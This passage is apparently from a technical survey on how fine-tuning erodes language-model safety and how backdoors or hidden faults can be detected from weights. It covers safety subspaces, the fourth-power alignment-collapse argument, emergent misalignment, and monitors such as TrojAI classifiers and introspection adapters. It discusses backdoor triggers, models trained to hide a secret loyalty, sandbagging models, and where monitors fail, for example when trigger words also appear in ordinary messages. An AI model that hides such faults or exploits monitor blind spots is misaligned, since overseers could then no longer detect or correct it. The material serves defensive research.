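Safety could still correspond to a few directions that each involve many weights. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on this idea, which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They started with the weight difference between a chat model and its base model, which AsFT also uses to define the alignment direction in its narrow safety basin.

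They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix in this difference, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size. The output directions of the k largest components form a matrix U_k, and

P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

projects onto the subspace they span. For a new fine-tuning update Δ, P_kΔ is the part inside the subspace and Δ − P_kΔ is the part outside it. For example, if Δ has rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) and the subspace contains only the first output, the projection keeps (3, 1) and sets the second row to zero. The sum of squared entries, or energy, falls from 30 to 10, so the projection keeps a third of the energy.

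The researchers fine-tuned each chat model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then applied only the part of each update inside the subspace. They compared the result with two controls, one using k components chosen at random from the same decomposition and the other using a subspace built from a random matrix. The table shows results for subspaces containing half the available directions. Mathematics scores are accuracies, and harm scores run from 1 to 5.

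| Model and measure | Chat model | Full update | Top directions | Random components | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harm | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B, harm | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

The top directions amplify both kinds of update, although they contain no more of either update's energy than the random subspaces do. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, helpful or harmful.

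The paper describes the amplification as equal, which fits the small Qwen model better than Llama-2. In Llama-2, the top directions produce 52% of the added harm, compared with 21% to 25% for the controls, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for the controls. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the wider gap for harm means these directions could still have some link to safety in Llama-2.

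The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. Mathematics and harm scores fell together, so the deletion did not remove harm selectively. Deleting the top directions reduced harm about as much as deleting random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability more.

They also compared the main subspaces of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should both use it, since they change safety in opposite directions. But these two kinds of update were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any of the five models, and harmful and mathematical updates often overlapped more. The results held for a model trained with direct preference optimisation, another common form of safety training. In two Qwen models, the projections barely changed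 general knowledge or refusals of harmless requests, so changes in these don't explain the harm scores.

The study repeated the tests with updates from training only on safe answers, which should isolate safety better than a full chat model does. But this training only lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. Because the improvement was so small, a subspace computed from these updates could easily miss the directions that make the official model safe.

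Also, the projection restricts only what each matrix can write to its output, not which inputs the matrix responds to. The test could therefore miss a safety mechanism that recognises harmful requests and then uses the same outputs as other behaviour.

### The case for safety-critical weights

Defenders of these methods can reply that overlap across ten datasets is a very strict test. Adding a dataset can never raise the IoU, because it cannot enlarge the intersection or shrink the union. Different lists may also be equally effective. If refusing a request takes several steps in sequence, damaging any one of them can stop the refusal, and a method may find different steps when given different requests. Li and colleagues call their results a diagnosis of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' practical success.

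The interventions transfer across datasets to some extent. Qi and colleagues chose weights using AdvBench requests, and adding noise to those weights also made models less safe on HarmBench and on a collection of jailbreaks. Choosing the weights with a different judge model barely changed the attack success rate in Llama-3-8B-instruct, which was 59.3% instead of 59.1%. They take this as evidence that the score captures the model's own safety mechanism. But similar effects don't show that the two judges produced the same list of weights, and both lists came from the same source of requests.

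Steering experiments are also compatible with the negative results. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in one fixed model, but they reject the stronger claim that safety occupies a stable subspace that a developer can edit without affecting other abilities. They tested only linear subspaces, so they could have missed a curved or distributed structure, such as the earlier condition ab < c. But such a structure would also be harder to turn into a simple check on the weights.

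A more direct experiment would compare the effects of freezing the weights on each list, not just which weights the lists contain. Researchers could take two lists with little overlap, one from requests about drugs and one from requests about cybercrime, and freeze each in turn while fine-tuning the model on both kinds of harmful data. If freezing either list protected the model against both, the small overlap would matter much less. If freezing each list protected only against its own topic, a safe region would need a separate set of conditions for every type of harm.

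## Studies that follow models through fine-tuning

Freezing experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how it became unsafe in between. To find out, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one. If models always became unsafe at the same place in weight space, or after the weights had moved in a recognisable way, a developer could stop a run in time.

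### The fourth-power law

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, because an unrelated update should be nearly perpendicular to them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that the first updates may be perpendicular but argue that the weights' path then bends towards those directions.

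They measure safety by the average log probability that the model gives to ideal safe responses. The alignment loss, Δu, is the fall in this number. They assume that the original model, θ*, already gives these responses exactly the right probabilities. Δu is then a KL divergence, which is zero at θ* and can't be negative, so for a small weight change Δθ,

Δu ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The argument needs three conditions:

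- Nearly all of the sensitivity in F lies in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the path into them. If H is the Hessian of that loss, the part of Hg in the sensitive directions, weighted by F, has a length of at least γ.

Springer and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously downhill. Expanding the path in the training time t gives

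θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

The term in t contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so the weighted distance moved there is about ½γt². Putting this distance into the formula for Δu gives

Δu ≈ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the alignment loss by 2⁴ = 16. If g had a substantial component in the sensitive directions from the start, the distance would grow in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

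A model with two weights, x and y, shows the bending. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, the alignment loss is ½y², and training starts at (0, 0). At first only x changes, but as x grows, the term xy pushes y upwards, and y is approximately t²/2 after training for time t. The alignment loss is about 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and about 0.0002, or 16 times as much, at t = 0.2.

### A gap in the proof

Springer and colleagues state the law as a lower bound on how fast the alignment loss grows early in training, but their proof doesn't establish it. The quadratic formula for Δu has an error of order |Δθ|³. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. With γ = 1 and an error of t³, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0000125 − 0.001, which is negative and so doesn't guarantee that the loss grows at all. The law also includes a factor that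 the proof doesn't produce, the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions.

The two-weight model shows that the gap matters. We can replace its alignment loss with ½(y − x²/2)², which is the KL divergence for a model whose output is normally distributed with mean y − x²/2 and variance 1. All three conditions still hold, with the same γ, but the perfectly safe models now form the curve y = x²/2, which the training path follows almost exactly. The alignment loss is about t⁸/128, far below t⁴/8 when t is small.

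An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, and adds the condition that the coupling γ must be stronger than the effect of this rotation. That condition fails in the modified example. Nobody knows whether it holds in a language model, since Springer and colleagues say that calculating the relevant curvature still takes too much compute. Unlike gradient flow, real fine-tuning takes finite, noisy steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Doubling the number of steps doubles t only if the learning rate is constant.

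### Experiments in support of the law

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the argument but did not measure how alignment loss grows over time, so the exponent of four has no direct experimental support.

One experiment estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has curvature in at most 100 directions, however many weights the model has. The steep decline in curvature across those directions is more informative.

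The other experiment computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from compressed versions of the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on seven datasets. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the ratings after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
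| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of explicitly harmful data, while the summaries and the mathematics problems scored much lower. But the mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the medical advice did, so a low overlap score didn't mean that a dataset was safe. With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relationship. Llama's harmfulness rating after LoRA training on the summaries or the mathematics problems was 1.10, no higher than before, although the paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

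Other evidence casts doubt on the condition that training starts out perpendicular to safety. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured the effect of the first training step. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code increased the preference for misaligned answers more than the same code from a security course did. The first step also predicted which prompts would shift most later in training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship reached full strength by step 20.

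This test didn't use the directions in F, so it doesn't directly refute the condition. It also gives little evidence about which dataset is more dangerous, because it mostly predicts how easily each prompt's answers shift under any training. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

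### How harmless fine-tuning breaks refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different account, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but this no longer leads it to refuse. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-instruct extra safety training on 256 examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions from Alpaca.

| Fine-tuning | Attack success | MMLU score |
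|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.5 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 85.7% | 52.5 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 74.8% | 30.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 24.5% | 67.5 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 58.8% | 64.5 |

When all the weights could change, attack success was lower after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples than on 100, although the longer run took about 50 times as many steps. Attack success therefore doesn't always rise with more training. The longer run also left the MMLU score not far above the 25 expected from guessing, so the model may have become less able to give harmful answers.

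Choosing Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage in some cases, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52%. Safety can therefore collapse without a few unusually harmful examples in the data.

To measure curvature, Guo and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix for each block of weights b from the gradients of 100 refusals. They call its largest eigenvalue the sharpness, A_b, and define curvature drift as

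log₁₀ (A_b after / A_b before).

Extra safety training reduced sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer (a drift of 1.05, where 1 means a tenfold increase). In a comparison using science questions instead of refusals, it rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training makes the final stage of producing a refusal fragile.

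This finding seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' claim that safety occupies sharply curved directions, because here the safest model is the flattest. But sharpness measured this way partly reflects how confidently the model predicts the refusals. For a single choice between two tokens, the squared gradient at the correct token's logit is (1 − p)², where p is that token's probability. It rises 100-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, when p falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The loss of refusals could therefore have caused the rise in sharpness rather than resulted from it, although a general loss of confidence wouldn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter.

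The evidence that the model still recognises harm comes from reading its internal state layer by layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, but this was nearly guaranteed, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow that layer. Copying earlier states restored less, and this is the result that bears on where the damage is.

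### When misalignment appears in a run

Fine-tuning on harmless data can break a model's refusals within 25 steps, whereas emergent misalignment often takes longer to appear than the narrow task takes to learn. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, using two random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They scored alignment by having the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust.

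Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did so with one. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment.

| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
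| DeepSeek-V3.1 base model | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B base model | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

Early stopping would have avoided detectable misalignment in five of the seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the checkpoints this requires, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

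These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment usually rises as training loss falls. Both can be true if a model reaches its best score on the coding task while its loss is still falling. Further training would then increase misalignment while adding little skill.

Early stopping didn't work as well on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and no run had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too similar to the behaviour the test measures. Truthfulness declined later, and early stopping avoided this decline in four of six cases.

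A checkpoint without significant misalignment may still be close to the boundary. The early-stopped versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 would both have passed an ordinary evaluation. Under adversarial prompts, however, the Qwen model behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version, while the DeepSeek model did no worse than its copy trained on secure code.

### Realignment and repeated cycles

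Some models recover quickly from unsafe fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues reduced attack success to 0% with 10 safety examples after the 100-example run, and with 50 after the 5,000-example run. Making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge needed for refusal intact. But they checked for side effects mainly with tests of knowledge and reading, which wouldn't show whether the repaired model also refused harmless requests.

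*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether recovery from emergent misalignment is equally fast. It trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it appeared to stay aligned through the second risky phase.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky data could misalign the model again. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the safe region was easy to reach and hard to leave. The study doesn't explain how length produced the effect.

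In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models on one combination of topic and task at a time, using three topics and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, but realigning the models with good examples from almost any combination brought it close to zero. A difference in response length could also have contributed. If it didn't, the result suggests that many training directions lead back to safe behaviour, which fits a large safe region better than a narrow path back to the starting model.

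### Sudden transitions

*An Emergent Mirage* also examined an earlier claim that misalignment begins with an abrupt turn in weight space. At each step, the researchers subtracted the current LoRA weights from those five steps earlier and from those five steps later, then computed the cosine similarity of the two differences. This similarity is −1 on a straight path and rises towards 1 as the turn gets sharper.

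The measure spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases it did not spike again, and it oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so a turn in the path was not a usable warning of misalignment in this model.

A behavioural score can also jump without an abrupt change in the weights. This could happen if the first token decides whether a model refuses, and the logit for refusing falls steadily relative to the logit for complying.

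| Refusal logit minus compliance logit | Refusals with sampling at temperature 1 | Refusals with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
| −1 | 27% | 0% |
| −4 | 2% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the whole change happens when the two logits are equal. Scoring answers with a judge model adds more thresholds. Nadaf found that his judge model gave only about ten different scores on a 100-point alignment scale, so the share of answers scoring below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

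Continuous measures can help distinguish between the two explanations. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's average confidence in the tokens that begin safe responses fell steadily during the run, and its safety rate fell with it. This looks more like a gradual decline than a sharp boundary.

The best evidence for a boundary comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked how far its weights moved along a "danger" direction, which they obtained by training a copy on harmful data. While this distance rose quickly from 0 to 6, a safety score from a reward model fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

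The weights moved fastest along the danger direction while the model was still fairly safe, so their speed would have been a misleading warning. This pattern also differs from the fourth-power argument, in which movement into the sensitive directions speeds up. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had left the safety basin, but a threshold in the score could produce a similar curve. In the table above, reducing the logit difference from 4 to 1 lowers the refusal rate by 25 percentage points, and the smaller step from 1 to −1 lowers it by 46.

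The distance of 6 also comes from a single run, and none of these studies has shown that the same cut-off works with other data, learning rates or scoring methods.

### What distance from the starting model predicts

The total distance that fine-tuning moves a model's weights is a poor guide to its safety. Fine-tuning on harmful requests moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights less than any of the other fine-tuning runs compared with random noise earlier.

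The distance between two models' outputs is a better predictor than the distance between their weights, at least for loss of general ability. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and tried to predict how much each model would forget. The size of the weight change did not predict forgetting consistently, but the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and starting models' outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

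Reinforcement learning forgot less because it reached solutions with a smaller divergence. When supervised fine-tuning on the image task used the labels that minimised the divergence, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The researchers measured knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than refusals, so the relationship may not carry over to safety. A divergence computed on the new task also misses any change that appears only on other prompts.

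Distance moved in activation space is also an unreliable sign of danger. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked checkpoints along seven directions related to alignment. Harmless fine-tuning could also move a model a long way, but the pattern of movement across the seven directions still separated harmless runs from dangerous ones. The researchers warn that such a monitor may need recalibrating for each new training set-up.

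## Detecting misbehaviour by inspecting weights

Monitors that measure outputs or activations can miss a backdoor if none of their prompts contains the trigger. The weights don't depend on the prompt, so a hidden behaviour might leave a trace in them even if nobody knows how to trigger it. One weight-based test is Fierro and Roger's comparison of weight differences with an "evil" direction. Other researchers train classifiers on many labelled models, examine the largest directions in a weight difference, or train models to describe their own weight changes in words.

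Most of this work concerns backdoors, because researchers can plant them and so know which models have them. Success with backdoors doesn't show that a method would also find misbehaviour that nobody planted.

### Classifiers trained on labelled models

Many of the tests come from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In a typical round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored networks for one kind of task and gave contestants some of them, labelled as clean or backdoored. They then ran the contestants' detectors on networks they had kept back. The main score became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

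Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a flat boundary in weight space can separate the two groups. Their method has four steps:

- Subtract the weights of the shared pretrained model, if there is one, and divide each array of weights by its standard deviation.
- Keep the 25 arrays that best separate clean from backdoored models on held-out examples.
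- Within those arrays, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups.
- Fit a weighted sum of these 1,000 values, with a cut-off.

The result is a half-space, like the one a steering direction defines, but labelled models determine its position. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on image recognition, 0.97 on question answering, and 0.96 on one set of object detectors. It scored 0.52 on a second set of object detectors, where the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. The best competing method scored 0.93 on that set using trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor.

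The method can still work when only the trigger is new. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, a version trained on one trigger pattern scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another.

It is not clear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights was distributed almost identically in clean and backdoored image classifiers, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of every array separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contain some information about whether a model is backdoored, though nobody has a good explanation for why.

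Large models are harder to classify as clean or backdoored from their weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, while trigger inversion was arguably more successful on larger ones. In a network with far more weights than its task needs, a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. The report cautions that size is not the only possible cause, since a larger model also gives the classifier more features and so requires more labelled examples.

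They also found "natural Trojans", vulnerabilities that a model develops by learning shortcuts from ordinary data. An attacker can exploit these much like planted backdoors, so a network that counts as clean in such a contest may still be unsafe.

### Reordered neurons and separately trained models

A classifier with a fixed coefficient for each weight relies on that weight having the same role in every model. This is a reasonable assumption for fine-tunes of one pretrained network, but not for separately trained networks, whose neurons can be in different orders.

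Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each array. A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) becomes the list (1, 2, 3, 5), and swapping its rows gives the same list. But the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 5) also gives that list, although no reordering of neurons turns one matrix into the other. Sorting therefore removes the symmetry but also discards information beyond the order of the neurons. The table gives AUCs with and without sorting.

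| Starting weights | Network and task | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Image transformer, road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Shared pretrained model | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Shared pretrained model | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
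| Shared pretrained model | Image transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with three of the four sets of separately trained networks and reduced accuracy on all three sets of fine-tunes.

A TrojAI team from the research institute SRI instead built classifiers from functions that ignore order. For example, any quadratic function of N numbers that doesn't depend on their order has the form

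a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²,

which has four coefficients instead of N² + N + 1. The team extended this idea to whole matrices, where rows and columns can be reordered separately. On networks that detect malicious PDF files, a classifier of this kind reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of the weights and eigenvalues. But analysing ten matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 weights took more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics processor has, and a language model's matrices are much larger.

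Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) report the most recent test on separately trained networks in *Weight Oracles*. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model to read the raw weights of a small transformer and answer questions about them, such as whether one path through the attention layer is unusually strong. The networks used for training had harmless defects, such as dead neurons or enlarged matrices, and none had a backdoor, so the method does not need labelled examples of the attack.

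On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the reader had an average AUC of 0.93 against a standard attack. It caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four attacks, some designed to evade detection, its AUC was 0.81. A simple statistic designed around the standard attack did slightly better than the reader on that attack. On a fainter version of the attack, the statistic did no better than guessing, while the reader had an AUC of 0.77.

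The target networks had only about 2,000 weights each. In all these tests, each detector compared networks with similar architectures and tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether detectors could compare language models from different developers.

### Classifiers for LoRA weights

People share LoRA weights in public repositories, usually with the name of the base model, so a detector can start from a known weight difference, the product BA. Different pairs of factors B and A can give the same product, and *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) proposes classifiers that treat such pairs alike. A simpler solution is to use the singular values of BA, which measure the size of the change along its main directions and are the same for all such pairs.

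*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each LoRA to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, two measures of how concentrated the singular values are, and a measure of how many extreme entries the matrix has. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 are more concentrated than 4, 3 and 3, because the largest makes up 80% of the total rather than 40%. The researchers expected backdoors to produce concentrated singular values because backdoors often link one trigger to one response.

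For each of three base models, researchers trained a classifier on 400 benign and 100 backdoored LoRAs and tested it on 50 of each kind. None of the three classifiers made a mistake. However, the test used the same two triggers as the training data, and the attacker made no attempt to evade detection.

*PEFTGuard* (2024), which applies a larger classifier to the full LoRA weights, reports accuracies of 98.3% to 100% against several attacks on Llama-2-7B. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which trains one detector on several datasets, attacks, ranks and types of fine-tuning, reports nearly perfect separation on familiar kinds of data and strong results on unfamiliar ones. Kabra and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that detectors that perform well on known attacks do not perform as well on new ones. Both readings can be right if accuracy is lower on new attacks but still high enough to be useful.

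Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested for general harmfulness instead of backdoors. The study used 38 LoRAs for a Llama model with three billion weights. Some came from preference training that rewarded either harmful or unhelpful responses, and the others came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A classifier perfectly separated the ordinary LoRAs from those trained to be harmful or unhelpful. But only the ordinary ones came from supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have detected just the training method.

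Comparing the harmful and unhelpful groups avoids this problem, since both used the same method. The classifier also separated these two groups perfectly, but the test set had only five LoRAs. Across 24 LoRAs, its score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

The classifier failed on LoRAs that Paul had constructed from activation-steering vectors. It ranked them all as healthier than every LoRA from harmful or unhelpful preference training (AUC 0.00), even though the constructed LoRAs left the model unable to write coherent text. A healthy score therefore meant only that a LoRA didn't resemble the bad ones in the training set.

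### Large directions in the weight difference

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents a method that needs no labelled models. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and applies singular value decomposition to the difference for two matrices in each layer. For each matrix, it keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

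As the model processes ordinary messages, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any message whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded so far, then widens that range to include it. If ordinary messages arrive in random order, the nth message has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the probability that the nth message causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this is 0.26% at the millionth message.

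The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoor in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of conversations that contained the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary messages. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary messages and so widened the range that the monitor treated as normal.

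This method finds the directions from weights alone, but it detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can protect a deployed model but can't show in advance that a checkpoint is safe. The paper also tries auditing three public chat models by running a million conversations through each and reading the most extreme ones for each direction. This revealed, for example, that Qwen's fine-tuning had encouraged emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

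However, the audit missed some topics. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the examples sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. The base model is also important to the method. When the researchers applied the method to a model's full weights instead of the difference from its base model's weights, detection ranged from perfect to near chance.

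### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

A developer could learn what has changed in a model from a description in words, but not from a score. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one base model in thousands of ways, each with a known description. They trained a single LoRA that, when added to any of these fine-tunes, makes the model give the right description. To examine a new fine-tune, they add the same LoRA and prompt the model to describe what it has learned. This involves running the model as well as using its weights, but it doesn't require an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

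In the main test, each of 4,760 fine-tunes made the model talk about a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained on 4,660 fine-tunes and tested on the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the fine-tuned model. The score stayed above 4.5 when they replaced the code with an invisible character.

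A LoRA trained to name hidden topics could barely summarise news stories that a model had learned, scoring 1.25. A LoRA trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. The researchers suggest that a behaviour may be detectable because the model partly activates it, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards through the circuit that recognises it.

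In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a Llama model with 70 billion weights and about 600 fine-tunes of six kinds. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden fault, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained not to admit it. An AI agent that could question the models and use the LoRA had ten guesses per model and found the fault 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

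They also tested nine models that answered harmful requests only in a secret code. The reports identified the missing refusals in 58% of attempts but never mentioned the code. The LoRA also tends to report behaviours from the training set in models that lack them, and the researchers list this high false-positive rate as a limitation. On two of the sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, 33% of responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 16% on similar models that weren't sandbagging.

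All these faults were deliberate, but Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They collected 213 public fine-tunes, tested each on 1,523 safety prompts, and trained a module to report whether a fine-tune was safer or riskier than its base model in each of 13 categories. Their version of the module processes the base model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately, so it can tell the two apart.

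The reports generalised to new models and new categories of harm, which is the best evidence here that accidental changes can be detected this way. But the training labels came from ordinary safety tests, so the module may also learn to overlook whatever those tests miss.

More varied training examples might help, and *WaXup* (2026) creates them cheaply by averaging the weights of existing fine-tunes.

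### False alarms when bad runs are rare

Most of these tests use similar numbers of good and bad models, whereas a developer would expect most training runs to be good. Suppose that 1 run in 200 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. The table shows the expected results over 20,000 runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
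| Good runs | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms (8.7%) are correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. At the error rates Kabra and colleagues report, 2.3% of alarms would be correct. A single report of sandbagging from the LoRA that Shenoy and colleagues trained would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1 in 200 to only about 1 in 96.

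Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 150 benign LoRAs across their three base models, but this is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. At that rate, only about a fifth of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every bad LoRA. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 benign LoRAs without a false alarm.

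A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding which runs to examine. In the example, the developer would investigate 5.5% of runs and find 95% of the bad ones. Among runs without an alarm, about 1 in 3,800 would be bad. These figures hold only if future bad runs resemble the ones used to measure the 95% detection rate, and many of the detectors above did worse on unfamiliar cases.

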